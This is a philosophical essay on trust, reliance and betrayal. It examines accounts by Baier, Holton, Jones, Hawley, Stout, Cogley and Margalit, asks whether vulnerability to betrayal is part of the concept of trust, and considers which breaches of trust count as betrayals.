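# Trust and betrayal, reliability and unpredictability

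## What trust, reliance, reliability and betrayal mean

Trust is an attitude people take towards those they depend on. A person can rely on a chair, the weather or a rival's greed, but most philosophers who write about trust think it involves something more than reliance. They disagree about what that is. One proposal, which has shaped much of the discussion since the 1980s, is that people who trust can be betrayed, whereas people who merely rely on someone or something can only be disappointed.

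Philosophers usually trace the proposal to Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Her best-known example is Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used them as a clock. If Kant had slept in one day, Baier remarks, the neighbours might have been disappointed with him, but he would not have let them down or betrayed their trust. They depended on his habits, whereas trusting someone, in her view, means depending on that person's good will. She draws the same distinction with a grocer's shop. After someone has poisoned food on its shelves, customers may have to keep buying there, and they may count on the new security guards to frighten poisoners off. They still rely on the people around them but no longer trust them.

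Baier wrote, "The trusting can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed." Later writers often keep only two of these three outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, a standard survey, quotes all three, but its list of what trust requires mentions vulnerability to betrayal and leaves out being let down. An earlier edition of the entry also quoted all three, then contrasted betrayal alone with disappointment. Stout, in *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty*, complains that most of the literature ignores the difference between being betrayed and being let down. A case of trust whose failure lets a person down without betraying them would fit what Baier wrote, but it would refute the shorter claim that all trust can be betrayed.

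Quotations of the sentence also tend to drop its first word, "the". By "the trusting" Baier means the people who trust. Both the encyclopedia and Stout quote her as writing that "trusting can be betrayed", which makes the victim an attitude rather than a person. Baier evidently saw no harm in the shorthand, since she talks of betrayed trust one sentence later. But betrayal wrongs people, and much of the confusion in this debate comes from such shorthand.

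### Definitions

Reliance is acting on the assumption that someone or something will do a certain thing, when one's success depends on it. Stout gives the example of a climber who lets go of the rock, so that only her partner's grip holds her. She acts on the assumption that her partner will hold on, and she can achieve her goal, which includes not being badly hurt, only if that assumption is correct. She need not feel confident that her partner will hold on. The philosopher Richard Holton, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that relying on something to happen only requires planning on its happening, and that people often have to plan on things they doubt.

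Trust has no agreed definition. The encyclopedia lists three requirements: the truster must be vulnerable to others, particularly to betrayal, and must rely on them to be both competent and willing. The first requirement makes betrayal part of trust before any argument about whether it belongs there. Most philosophers add that trust is reliance plus something else, but they disagree about what. Baier suggests good will. Katherine Hawley, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, rejects good will in favor of a commitment by the person trusted. Others think that trusting people is simply relying on them because the risk seems low.

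A few writers doubt that trust is even a kind of reliance. Stout discusses a case from Christopher Thompson and Harold Noonan in which a friend offers to buy the drinks for your party, not knowing that you already have them. You let him do it so as not to undermine his confidence. Thompson and Noonan think that you trust him to buy the drinks but do not rely on him to, since the party will have drinks either way. Stout replies that you do rely on him, but for a different goal, because you want him to be the one who supplies the drinks. This seems right about this case, but it also shows how easily one can find a goal that makes trust count as reliance. A working definition should therefore be minimal. Trust is the attitude or conduct towards another that most philosophers take to involve more than reliance, and what more it involves is an open question.

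Something is reliable if it is very likely to do what is required of it under stated conditions. Engineers use the word in roughly this way when they talk about brakes and pumps. Reliability therefore depends on both the task and the conditions. A lift may be reliable up to its load limit and dangerous above it. A clock that is always five minutes slow is an unreliable guide to the time for anyone who doesn't know it is slow. A thing can be reliable even if nobody relies on it; Kant's habits would have been just as regular if his neighbours had never noticed them.

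Trustworthiness is the property that makes someone or something a proper object of trust, so any uncertainty about what trust is carries over to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls trustworthiness "a kind of reliability" but concedes that it is not obvious which kind. In one of its examples, an employer reliably treats the women on his staff reasonably well because he wants to keep them near him for his sexual daydreams. The women would hardly call him trustworthy if they knew the reason. If they are right, trustworthiness depends on a person's motive as well as on how likely he is to behave well.

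### Attitudes, properties, events and responses

These terms, together with betrayal and disappointment, name four different kinds of thing.

| Kind | Where someone trusts | Where someone merely relies | Where to look for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | trust | reliance | in the person who depends |
| Property | trustworthiness | reliability | in whoever or whatever that person depends on |
| Event | breach of trust, betrayal | failure | at the time when things go wrong |
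| Response | feeling let down, feeling betrayed | disappointment | in the person who depended, afterwards |

"Attitude" is a loose label for the top row, which also covers conduct. Stout points out that a climber in difficulty may grab the hand of a partner she does not generally trust because there is nothing else to grab. In doing so she is trusting him to hold on, although her attitude is distrust.

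A breach of trust is a failure to do what one was trusted to do. What counts as a breach depends on what the truster entrusted, and someone with good intentions can still commit one. Baier imagines a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting it. He means well, but he has acted in an untrustworthy way as a babysitter, though few people would say that he had betrayed anyone. A betrayal is a wrong done to someone by failing them in a way that their relationship forbids, though philosophers dispute the exact conditions. These definitions leave open whether every breach is a betrayal, because much of the literature disputes that question.

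The responses include what philosophers call reactive attitudes, such as resentment, gratitude and the feeling of having been betrayed. Despite their name, they belong in the bottom row. Resenting someone means treating them as answerable for what they did. Disappointment need not involve this, since a farmer can be disappointed by the rain without blaming it. De Fine Licht and Brülde (2021), in *On Defining "Reliance" and "Trust"*, use this contrast to test definitions. They think a good definition of trust should explain why people blame those who breach their trust but tend only to be disappointed when mere reliance fails.

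Two of the words in the table, "disappointment" and "betrayal", can name either a feeling or what someone did or failed to do. "Disappointment" usually names a feeling, but Hinchman, in *Disappointed Yet Unbetrayed*, stipulates that Ben disappoints Alice's trust whenever he does not do what she trusted him to do, whatever she feels about it and whether or not he wronged her. That is a sensible stipulation, but a reader who applies it to Baier will misread her, because Kant's neighbours are disappointed in the ordinary sense. "Betrayal" can name a wrong or the feeling of being wronged. A friend who sells your letters has betrayed you even if you never find out, and a jealous husband may feel betrayed by a wife who has done nothing wrong.

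Reliability is a property and trust is an attitude, so unpredictability does not stand to reliability as betrayal stands to trust. The opposite of reliability is unreliability, a high probability of failing at the required task. A machine can be unreliable before it is ever used, whereas a betrayal is an event that happens at a particular time. Unpredictability is an observer's uncertainty about what something will do, given what the observer knows, so it can change when the observer learns something, even if the machine stays the same.

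### Three readings of the claim

The claim that trust involves betrayal can mean three things. On the possibility reading, anyone who trusts someone can be betrayed by that person. On the readiness reading, the truster is disposed to feel betrayed if that person fails them. On the fittingness reading, feeling betrayed would be an appropriate response to the failure, whether or not the truster would feel it.

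Suppose Ana goes away for a week and leaves her key with her neighbour Tom, trusting him to feed her cat. Tom could betray her by taking the key with no intention of feeding the cat, so the possibility reading holds. But Ana is placid and takes nothing personally. If she came home to a starving cat and learned that Tom had never meant to come, she would not feel betrayed. She would look after the cat and use a cattery next time. The readiness reading therefore seems to fail, unless its defenders say that Ana never really trusted Tom, or that she is disposed to feel betrayed but her temperament hides it. Her sister might still tell her that she has every right to feel betrayed, as the fittingness reading implies. But if Tom had failed to feed the cat because he was unconscious in hospital all week, a feeling of betrayal would be out of place. The fittingness reading is therefore false if it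 covers every failure, though it is plausible for Ana and Tom if it is limited to some.

Some of these readings can be true when others are false. It is natural to think that feeling betrayed is appropriate only when someone has in fact betrayed you. If so, the fittingness reading implies the possibility reading. The readiness reading implies neither of the others. A man may be disposed to feel betrayed by his car every time it fails to start, but this doesn't show that the car can betray him or that his feeling is appropriate.

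All three readings appear in the literature, often without labels. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy starts from the possibility reading, describing trust as an attitude that brings some vulnerability to betrayal. Holton's account is the standard source of the readiness reading. According to the same encyclopedia's summary, Hawley argues from fittingness that it would be inappropriate to feel betrayed by a shelf that gives way under a vase, while misplaced trust does warrant that feeling. An objection to one reading may not apply to the other two. For example, Ana's placid temper is a problem for Holton's account but not for Hawley's.

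Hinchman (2017), in *On the Risks of Resting Assured*, reports that some critics of moralised accounts of trust think the risk of betrayal in itself adds nothing to the risk of disappointment. If they are right, betrayal cannot be what sets trust apart.

### Conceptual and verbal links

Much of the evidence for the claim consists of remarks about what it would be right to say. The University of St Andrews' *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment*, a short introduction to Hawley's work, observes that it would be wrong to say a chair has betrayed us when it gives way, but that we can say this of a family that abandons us. Hardly anyone will disagree, but a remark can be wrong to make either because it is false or because speakers don't put those words together, and it is easy to confuse the two.

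The link between debt and default is conceptual, because it depends on what a debt is. A borrower can default on a debt, but nobody can default on a gift they have received, and this would remain true in a language with quite different words for debts and gifts. Someone who worries about defaulting on a birthday present has misunderstood what a present is. The link between "sheep" and "flock" is verbal, because it depends on English speakers' habit of calling a group of sheep a flock and a group of cows a herd. A foreigner who speaks of a herd of sheep sounds odd but has made no mistake about sheep, and in German he could have used *Herde* for both groups.

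English speakers talk of betraying someone's trust but almost never of betraying someone's reliance. The meaning of "betray" might require trust, as the meaning of "default" requires a debt. In that case, a person who says that her alarm clock betrayed her has misunderstood either what betrayal is or what a clock is. The pairing might equally be a convention of usage, like saying "a flock of sheep" but "a herd of cows". Both kinds of link make the wrong combination sound wrong, so intuitions about how a sentence sounds cannot settle the question alone.

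A definition can't settle whether trust can always be betrayed. If a philosopher reserves the word "trust" for reliance that can be betrayed, the link holds without exception, but only because of that choice. De Fine Licht and Brülde take a sensible middle course. They want a definition of trust to fit ordinary usage and explain people's intuitive judgements about trust, but they make this only one of eight conditions because everyday thinking may itself be confused. Ordinary usage also doesn't fit neatly with the idea that all trust can be betrayed. As they point out, people speak seriously of trusting governments and large institutions, and a definition that excludes this usage needs a justification.

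The first question is whether the link between trust and betrayal belongs to the concept of trust or only to the words. The second is whether reliability has its own counterpart to betrayal, such as unpredictability. If the link is conceptual, a machine that cannot betray anyone cannot be trusted either, however well it works, and people can only rely on it. If the link is only verbal, the oddity of saying that a machine betrayed its user doesn't settle whether anyone can trust it. In that case, how a reliable thing can go wrong may matter more than whether to call it "betrayal".

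## The case that trust includes vulnerability to betrayal

The case for a conceptual link often begins with two people who depend on others for the same thing. Kirton, in *Matters of Trust as Matters of Attachment Security*, imagines that John and Maria each have an essay due at a journal tonight and no time to buy dinner. John knows that his flatmate Elis is going shopping, and that he can take some of Elis's food from the shared fridge without Elis noticing. Maria's flatmate Izzy has told her not to worry, because she will buy Maria some food and Maria can pay her back later. If Elis and Izzy both come home with nothing, John and Maria go equally hungry. But John has only had his plans frustrated, whereas Izzy has betrayed Maria, or at least let her down. (Kirton uses "betrayal" as shorthand for a family of personal harms that includes being let down, so his claim is closer to Baier's original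 sentence than it looks.)

Maria and John lose the same dinner, so Maria must have had something else at stake. Defenders of the link between trust and betrayal say this is what trust adds to reliance. But the cases also differ in other ways. Only Izzy made a promise, Elis has no idea that John is counting on him, and John is planning to steal from Elis. Any of these differences might explain why only Maria has a grievance. The two cases show that reliance alone does not expose people to betrayal, but they don't settle whether trust does.

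Betrayal can also occur without any practical loss. Kelsall, in a 2024 article in the *Journal of Value Inquiry*, describes a woman, Sally, who trusts Joanne with a dark secret. Joanne tells Arabella, who dies in a car accident on her way to spread it around town. The secret never gets out, but Joanne has still betrayed Sally. Hinchman argues that someone can betray your trust even while doing what you trusted them to do. An example might be a nephew who keeps his promise to visit his aunt in hospital only to get her house keys. These cases count against the critics who think that the risk of betrayal adds nothing to the risk of disappointment. They also support the possibility reading, since Joanne wrongs Sally whether or not Sally finds out.

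### What the confidence trickster lacks

Baier thought trust goes beyond mere reliance by relying on another person's good will. Richard Holton, in *Deciding to Trust, Coming to Believe* (1994), replied that confidence tricksters rely on good will too. In Kirton's example, Maria has no deadline and falsely tells Izzy that she can't afford to pay her back yet. Maria relies on Izzy's kindness but doesn't trust her, except perhaps to be gullible.

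Holton's own proposal draws on the philosopher Peter Strawson, who contrasted two ways of regarding other people. We can hold them answerable for what they do, and so resent, thank or forgive them, or we can treat them as we would a machine, as something to manage or work around. Holton calls the first the participant stance and defines trust as reliance from within it. On his account, a person who trusts has a "readiness to feel betrayal should it be disappointed, and gratitude should it be upheld". The trickster has no such readiness, because he treats his victim as an instrument. If she walks away, he has only lost some money. He relies on her good will but doesn't trust her, so Holton concludes that he lacks the participant stance.

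The same idea explains why, in Holton's example, a climber might take her companion's hand rather than a rope she thinks equally reliable. Holton thinks she can have a reason to take the hand, because doing so is an act of trust and brings the two climbers a little closer. She would have no such reason if trust were only confidence that something will hold. Holton also thinks that trust does not require confidence. In the game where people fall backwards for others to catch them, a nervous player may decide to fall without believing that anyone will catch her, and Holton counts this as trust.

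The example of the hand and the rope gives good support to the claim that trusting a partner differs from relying on equipment. It gives less support to the claim that trust includes vulnerability to betrayal. The hand is attractive because of its effect on the friendship, and a climber could value that effect without being at all disposed to feel betrayed if the hand slipped.

Holton's definition is the clearest statement of the readiness reading, and the trickster is supposed to support it. But a vain trickster might be sincerely outraged when his victim backs out after all the trouble he took over her. He relies on her and is ready to feel betrayed, so Holton's account seems to count him as trusting her. *Demoralising Trust*, a paper that criticises moralised accounts of trust, sets out a version of the view that avoids this problem, on which people who trust count on someone in a way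 that would warrant feeling betrayed if that person inexcusably failed them. The vain trickster's outrage is unwarranted, so on this version he doesn't trust his victim. The trickster example therefore supports the fittingness reading better than the readiness reading it was meant to support. According to *Demoralising Trust*, Holton drew back from his earlier emphasis on betrayal in a 2017 chapter with Jacopo Domenicucci.

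### When feeling betrayed is appropriate

If a failure of trust can warrant feeling betrayed when a failed con does not, something must explain the difference. Like Baier, Karen Jones ties trust to good will, but in *Trust as an Affective Attitude* (1996) she argues that to trust someone is to be optimistic about their good will and to expect them to respond favourably to one's dependence on them. This optimism is a feeling rather than a prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Jones's warning that trust "gives rise to selective interpretation" of evidence, which makes trusters easy to fool. *Demoralising Trust* explains that the optimism rests on a favourable view of the other person's character, though the standard can be low. To feel safe in a public place, one need only think that strangers bear one no ill will.

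Jones then argues that only things with wills can be trusted, because only they can have good will. "Machinery can be relied on, but only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted," she writes, as quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. She interprets "will" broadly enough that firms and government bodies have one. Vulnerability to betrayal follows from this view. If Maria is counting on Izzy's good will, and Izzy's failure shows that Izzy had none, Maria has learned something worse than that her forecast was wrong. This supports the fittingness reading for failures that reveal a lack of good will, but it doesn't support the readiness reading, because someone as placid as Ana could have the same optimism about good will.

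This argument assumes that trust concerns good will, but in some ordinary cases it seems not to. *Demoralising Trust* points out that patients trust their doctors to give them an honest diagnosis, which a doctor too concerned with kindness might be reluctant to give. Jones's own later work allows trusters to count on a wider range of motives. Other philosophers have replaced good will with something more plainly moral. Carolyn McLeod proposes that trusters expect moral integrity, so a failure will look to them like a moral one, which makes feeling betrayed appropriate, at least at first sight. Philip Nickel proposes that trusters ascribe a moral obligation to the people they trust, who can be blamed for failing to meet it. These proposals still treat betrayal as a consequence of what trusters expect, but they disagree about what trusters expect.

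Hawley removes motives from the account. She begins with an objection to Holton, which Kirton reports. In the example, one partner in a couple has come to rely on the other to cook dinner. Gratitude would be appropriate when dinner appears, so the relying partner is taking the participant stance. But if the other partner has never undertaken to cook, it would not be appropriate to feel betrayed when there is no dinner. Hawley thinks the missing element is a commitment.

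Her best-known example concerns a colleague who is a bad judge of quantities and always brings too much lunch to work. Someone else relies on eating the leftovers, but the colleague has no commitment to feed anyone. In a second version, the two regularly enjoy eating together. The colleague describes what she is planning to bring tomorrow, and the other says how much he is looking forward to it. If she then brings nothing and he goes hungry, Hawley thinks it reasonable for him "to feel betrayed and expect apologies". This version adds a friendship as well as a commitment, so the friendship might explain the sense of betrayal. The example of the couple's dinner helps to answer this objection, because the couple are much closer but have no commitment about dinner, and betrayal seems out of place. Together, the lunch and dinner examples make a better-controlled comparison than the case of John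 and Maria.

Hawley defines trusting someone to do something as believing that she is committed to doing it and relying on her to meet that commitment. Distrusting her means believing she is committed but not relying on her to follow through. People can acquire commitments without making a promise, through their roles, convention or mutual expectation, or even by accident if they fail to warn others off. Even answering the question "are there any beers in the fridge?" commits a person to telling the truth about the beer.

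Another argument for this definition starts from distrust. As the University of St Andrews explains in its introduction to Hawley's work, I don't rely on my table to tell the time, or on my friends to buy me champagne five days a week. It would be strange to say that I distrust the table, and cruel to say it of my friends. So distrust must be more than an absence of reliance, and Hawley's explanation is that neither the table nor my friends ever had a commitment to do these things. This seems to me the strongest part of the case for a conceptual link, because it gives a reason to include commitment in trust without appealing to betrayal.

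Breaking a commitment without an excuse wrongs the person who was relying on it, and that person can then appropriately feel betrayed.

This supports the fittingness reading, but only for cases where the failure is inexcusable and the commitment exists. On Hawley's definition, a truster only has to believe that the commitment exists. If a guest wrongly thinks that his host agreed to meet him at the station, he trusts her to be there and may feel betrayed when she isn't, but she has done nothing to deserve that reaction.

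### Where the vulnerability comes from

Philosophers who use betrayal to explain trust often say little about what betrayal is. In *Trust and betrayal*, a doctoral thesis completed in 2011, Jacoby (2022) gives two reasons why they need an account of it. First, betrayal is supposed to distinguish trust from mere reliance, and it can't do that unless we know what betrayal is. Second, people who have been betrayed face particular difficulties in trusting again, which a theory of trust ought to describe.

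The first reason matters more here because the usual explanation risks being circular. If betrayal is simply a breach of trust, then saying that trust is reliance that can be betrayed only says that trust is reliance that counts as trust. Jacoby treats betrayal as a type of disloyalty, which avoids the circle if loyalty can be explained without mentioning trust. It probably can, since an officer may owe loyalty to a general who has never trusted him.

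Jacoby also infers from the possibility reading that if trusting means risking betrayal, every instance of trust involves accepting that others might betray us. This inference needs a further assumption, because people run many risks they have never considered, let alone accepted. Jacoby allows that the risk may fade into the background for most trusters, but a small child who trusts her mother has presumably never considered it at all.

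Kirton instead asks why people are vulnerable to feeling betrayed in the first place. He thinks commitments can't be the whole answer, and his main example is a navy veteran whose case Judith Herman retells in *Trauma and Recovery*. After his ship sank, the man spent about twelve hours in the water with eight or nine others, clinging to a raft. A destroyer arrived and took the officers off the lifeboats first, although they were already relatively safe. The men on the raft waited another six or seven hours, and some drowned. Realising that his own side thought him expendable upset the veteran most, more than the attack or the fear of death. Yet the navy had made no commitment to rescue him first. Its procedure was to rescue the officers first, and on Kirton's reading the veteran knew this.

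Kirton's explanation comes from attachment theory, which the psychologists John Bowlby and Mary Ainsworth developed to describe the bond between children and their caregivers. In the "strange situation" experiment, a caregiver leaves a child in a room with a stranger and later comes back. Most children go to the caregiver for reassurance, while some scold her and others ignore her. Kirton thinks that adults keep a version of this need. They want to matter to other people, and to the groups they belong to, for more than their usefulness. A breach of trust can show them that they do not, and betrayal hurts fundamentally because it is a rejection. The trickster avoids this hurt because he never put himself in a position where his victim could reject him.

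This fits the veteran very well, and it explains why Joanne's indiscretion hurts Sally even though the secret stays safe. It fits tradesmen less well. Kirton accepts that people trust plumbers without being attached to them, but replies that people are attached to a wider social group, and that a plumber's failure can make them feel that they count for little in it. He cites the harm that isolation does to prisoners in solitary confinement and to long-distance solo sailors. This is good evidence that people need company, but much weaker evidence that a customer whose boiler is still broken is worried about her place in society. She may simply be angry that the plumber broke his word.

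Kirton says explicitly that his account concerns the feeling of betrayal, not the act. It therefore supports a form of the readiness reading, on which trusters are susceptible to feeling betrayed, but does not bear on the fittingness reading. The veteran felt betrayed even if no one was to blame for betraying him. Kirton also argues that if something can be betrayed, it must have been a matter of trust. This is the converse of the disputed claim that trust includes vulnerability to betrayal.

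Using attachment to defend a conceptual link faces a further difficulty, even if Kirton is right about human beings. A creature with no need to belong might still rely on others to keep their commitments and hold them responsible when they didn't. Kirton would say that it was not vulnerable in the way trusters are, but one could equally say that it trusted people and was hard to hurt. If the second description is right, the link between trust and feeling betrayed is a fact of human psychology rather than a conceptual or verbal one. Similarly, hungry people become irritable, but irritability is not part of what hunger is.

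### The broken-down car

In the most popular argument for the link between trust and betrayal, Kelsall asks us to picture a man who throws up his hands in front of his broken-down car and declares, "you have betrayed me!" His frustration is reasonable, but his outburst is absurd because a car can't wrong anyone. If a dodgy salesman had deceived him into buying the car, he could justifiably feel betrayed, since he was entitled to expect honesty from the salesman. Kelsall takes this to confirm that betrayal goes with trust and not with mere reliance.

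The intuition is strong, but it shows only that cars cannot betray people. To conclude that nobody can trust a car, we must also assume that people can trust only what can betray them, which is the claim in dispute. A philosopher who thinks that drivers can trust their cars will find the outburst just as absurd, because cars cannot betray anyone. Similarly, a woman who told the city of Lisbon that it had jilted her would seem to have misunderstood cities, but it would not follow that she couldn't love Lisbon, or that love requires the possibility of being jilted.

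A better test would use a sentence about trust. A driver who says she trusts her old car to get her over the mountains doesn't sound confused about cars. Defenders of the link may be right that she is using "trust" loosely, to mean that she relies on the car with confidence. But they need a separate argument for this, because the absurdity of the man's outburst doesn't show it.

The comparison with the salesman is also uneven, because the salesman lied and the car merely stopped. A fairer comparison would be with a chauffeur who faints at the wheel. Shouting "you have betrayed me!" at him would be nearly as misplaced as shouting it at the car, so some of the absurdity comes from how the car failed rather than from its being a car. Still, the chauffeur could betray his employer on another day, which the car never could. That is good evidence for a conceptual link between betrayal and the ability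 to wrong someone, but not yet evidence about trust.

Kelsall himself does not think that trust as such makes people vulnerable to betrayal. In one of his examples, Sarah needs a cat sitter and has two friends she considers equally competent and willing. She asks the one who lives on her street, because the other lives in the next town. It would be odd to say that she doesn't trust the second friend, but that friend cannot betray her over the cat, because she never asked them to look after it. Kelsall concludes that trust is a belief about what someone would do if one relied on them to keep a commitment. People become vulnerable to betrayal by actually relying on someone in this way, which he calls trusting reliance, and trust only disposes them to do so. Defenders of the possibility reading can reply that Sarah would be open to betrayal by the second friend if she acted on her trust. This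 weakens their view slightly, since it gives up the claim that everyone who trusts is already vulnerable.

### What a verbal link leaves unexplained

Demanding an apology from a car, or forgiving it, is as absurd as accusing it of betrayal, even though neither requires the word "betray" or "trust". If the absurdity came from a merely verbal link between those words, it should disappear when the words change, as the oddity of "herd of sheep" does when "herd" becomes "flock".

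Hawley's lunch example is even harder to reconcile with the verbal claim. The conventions of English are the same in both versions of the story, and the same person goes without the same food. The only difference is that in one version the colleague has made a commitment, which entitles the hungry man to an apology. A convention about which words go together doesn't explain why a conversation about tomorrow's lunch would have this effect. An account on which trust involves commitment does explain it, and also explains why no one distrusts a table for failing to tell the time.

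The conceptual claim also makes sense of the effects of betrayal. Jacoby lists resentment, hostility and a loss of confidence in knowing whom to trust among them, and adds that these are not always bad, since they can stop a victim from trusting again too quickly. Someone who discovers that a ladder is rotten buys another, but someone who discovers that a friend has been selling her secrets may start to wonder about her other friends and her own judgement. If trusting her friend meant expecting him to honour a commitment or to care about her, his failure bears directly on those expectations in a way that a rule about the verb "betray" does not.

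All of this could be true of one kind of trust but not of others. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Faulkner distinguishes predictive trust from affective trust. Predictive trust is relying on someone to do something and believing that they will do it. Faulkner considers this a genuine kind of trust, but thinks the truster can only be disappointed when it goes wrong. Affective trust involves expecting that the other person ought to prove dependable and will do so for that reason. In his view, only affective trust can be betrayed, and its link with betrayal is conceptual. Anyone who wants to extend that link to all trust must show that predictive trust is merely confident reliance. The examples of Maria's dinner, Sally's secret and the shared lunch cannot show this, because in each of them someone had already made a commitment to someone else.

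## Breaches of trust that are not betrayals

An author agrees with a journal editor to submit a paper by a certain date, and then misses the deadline without an excuse. He has broken a commitment the editor was relying on, so on Hawley's account the editor could appropriately feel betrayed. Stout, who gives the example in *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty*, thinks that feeling would be "entirely inappropriate". The editor may resent the author or be annoyed with him, but he has only let her down.

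Stout lists several other breaches that he does not count as betrayals. A goalkeeper covers most of the goal and trusts a defender to stop the ball at the near post, but the defender doesn't. A climber drops the rope his partner is hanging from. A stranger gives someone the wrong time. Someone accepts money after promising not to spend it on drugs, then buys drugs with it.

These cases are not equally strong. The defender and the climber have presumably made mistakes, and so has the stranger, unless he was lying. Hardly anyone thinks an honest mistake is a betrayal, and philosophers who link trust with betrayal can limit their claim to inexcusable failures. The cases of the author who is late and the broken promise about drugs are stronger, because neither person has an excuse. If Stout is right about them, the fittingness reading is too broad even when it covers only inexcusable failures.

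He then changes the story slightly so that the author finishes the paper but sends it to a rival journal. The editor is no worse off, since she has no paper either way, but now she may feel betrayed. The same distinction appears in Stout's example of bank robbers who rely on their getaway driver to steal a fast car and bring it to the robbery. She lets them down if she fails to bring one but betrays them if she tells the police about the plan, even though the robbery fails either way.

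Stout uses loyalty to explain why the driver betrays the gang when she goes to the police but not when she fails to bring the car. Intention doesn't explain the difference. If she deliberately stayed in bed and brought no car, the gang would be furious, but "betrayed" would still seem too strong. Malice doesn't explain it either. The author who prefers the rival journal may wish the editor no harm and only want a more impressive line on his CV.

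### Collaboration and loyalty

Stout begins with trust in general, which he takes to be making oneself reliant on someone within a joint enterprise. A trusts B to do something when A does her part in a collaboration while relying on B to do his. Trust therefore relates four things: two people and what each of them does. The goalkeeper, for example, covers the rest of the goal, trusting the defender to cover the near post. Kant's neighbours relied on him without trusting him, because he and they were not doing anything together. Two people who independently look for a present for the same friend share an aim but do not collaborate, so their search does not involve trust.

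Stout needs a broad notion of collaboration to cover all trust in this way. A soldier who comes out of the bushes waving a white flag is collaborating with the enemy who holds his fire, because it takes two to surrender. It also takes two to tell someone something, so a stranger's answer about the time counts as well. Stout does not try to explain how working together differs from working separately towards the same goal, so it is hard to tell what falls outside collaboration. For example, it takes two to pay a ransom. A kidnapper who releases his hostage before counting the money is doing his part and relying on the family to have done theirs, so on Stout's account he seems to trust them. Baier listed the kidnapper among people who rely on others without trusting them. Stout could accept that this kidnapper trusts the family, but he would then lose some of the contrast between trust and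 mere reliance that he set out to explain.

Even so, Stout's account allows for trust without any risk of betrayal, as he intends. On his definition, A betrays B when their relationship consists partly in a commitment to be loyal, B trusted A to keep that commitment by letting A into the relationship, and A fails to keep it. Only some collaborations depend on loyalty. The members of a trainspotting club work together, but the club doesn't take sides, so loyalty isn't essential to membership. A football club competes with others, so a player who throws a match for a gambling syndicate has been disloyal.

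The definition also separates failures within one relationship. Stout thinks a husband who stops loving his wife may breach a commitment but does not betray her, whereas he does betray her if they have a monogamous marriage and he has an affair. People can also feel disloyal when they owe no loyalty. Stout imagines that Nick always cuts his hair, and that one day, in a hurry, he goes to Nick's rival, Simon. Stout might feel like a traitor, but the feeling would be irrational because he never committed himself to Nick.

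Stout thinks that loyalty always excludes someone. He takes this idea from the legal theorist George Fletcher, who holds that people can be loyal only where a third party competes for their loyalty, such as another lover or an enemy nation. The philosopher John Kleinig disagrees. He points out that a loyal friend will get up at two in the morning to fetch you when your car has broken down, even though no third party is involved. Stout replies that the friend is showing love rather than loyalty. He thinks we would doubt the loyalty of someone who claimed to be loyal and would do anything for a friend except take her side against other people, because he was too cowardly. He adds that failing to stand up for a friend under attack is a betrayal, while staying in bed when her car breaks down is not.

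He is probably right about the car, but little is at stake in a late lift home. A reviewer of Avishai Margalit's *On Betrayal* (2017) in The New York Review of Books counts abandoning a lover or friend who is ill as a betrayal. A man who leaves his wife in the week she learns she has cancer, because he cannot face it, has surely betrayed her, though he has not left her for anyone else. Stout could say that the man has taken his own side against hers, but the author who missed his deadline also put himself first. If people can be disloyal merely by preferring themselves, almost every inexcusable breach of trust is disloyal, and the contrast between the late author and the one who went to a rival disappears. The husband's case suggests that a betrayal need not involve a third party, though many do.

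### Ruptured relationships

Cogley, in *Trust and the Trickster Problem*, had already tied betrayal to relationships, but without making loyalty essential. He starts with a confidence trickster, Bernie Madoff, who ran a vast fraud in which he paid earlier investors with money from later ones. Cogley imagines Madoff telling a potential investor that he needs her money to complete a deal, correctly believing that the thought that he is counting on her will move her. Madoff then meets almost every condition in Jones's account of trust, yet it would be unreasonable for him to feel betrayed if the investor turned him down.

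Cogley argues that Holton's participant stance doesn't help, even when spelled out. The philosopher Pamela Hieronymi had suggested that trusting someone involves a special focus on that person's reasons for acting. Cogley imagines that a city has hired him to ask drivers why they stop at a junction. One says she stops because she is worried about accidents. On his way home, he meets her at another junction, and she pulls out in front of him. He knows her reasons for stopping because she told him, but he would feel angry rather than betrayed.

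Cogley argues that philosophers have used the feeling of betrayal as a test for trust without examining that feeling. Feeling betrayed and feeling disappointed can both consist of anger, sadness or disgust, so they must differ in what they are about. His example is Elizabeth Edwards, whose husband, the former US presidential candidate John Edwards, had an affair. She wrote that she cried, screamed and threw up when she found out. In Cogley's view, she felt betrayed rather than merely sad because her feelings were about the rupture of an important relationship.

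He thinks that people in relationships such as friendship, marriage and parenthood owe each other good will and ought to be moved by the thought that the other person is counting on them. He calls this the trust norm. Trusting someone partly means believing that such a relationship entitles you to their good will. Madoff knows that he is only pretending to be the investor's friend, so he does not believe that she owes him anything.

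This solves the trickster problem, but it explains less about the getaway driver. She has the same relationship with the gang whether she stays in bed or goes to the police. Cogley could plausibly say that only going to the police ruptures it, but he would then need to explain why one failure ruptures a relationship and another only strains it. Stout's idea of taking sides gives at least a partial answer.

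In *Why Betrayal?*, the opening chapter of *On Betrayal*, Margalit also ties betrayal to relationships, arguing that it is always the betrayal of a "thick" human relationship. His models are family and friendship, but he extends the idea to political and religious communities and to social classes, whose members may never meet. Thin relationships hold between strangers. He thinks people can trust each other in both kinds of relationship. Two strangers on a beach who take turns minding each other's belongings show thin trust, while a couple who vow to cherish each other in sickness and in health show thick trust. A stranger who runs off with your bag has exploited you, but he has not betrayed you if betrayal requires a thick relationship.

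Margalit's view helps explain why betrayal hurts. The New York Review of Books describes betrayal in love or friendship as "a kind of 'epistemic shock'", in which someone discovers she was never as special to the other person as she had thought. The review also distinguishes breaking a relationship from leaving it. People may end a friendship or emigrate without betraying anyone. But according to Rousseau, citizens may not leave a republic while it is in danger.

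The same reviewer rejects Margalit's claim that betrayal requires a thick relationship. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, had called Czechoslovakia a faraway country of which the British knew nothing, and at Munich in 1938 he agreed to let Hitler take part of it. The Labour leader, Clement Attlee, said that a democratic people had been betrayed. The reviewer thinks Attlee was right, although relations between the British and the Czechs were thin. Margalit might reply that democracies have a thick relationship with one another. But if we count a relationship as thick whenever we recognise a betrayal in it, we can't use his claim to tell which breaches are betrayals. *Think and thin* (Ashenden and Hess, 2022) also objects to his use of thick and thin to sort relationships, and prefers Judith Shklar's more political account of betrayal.

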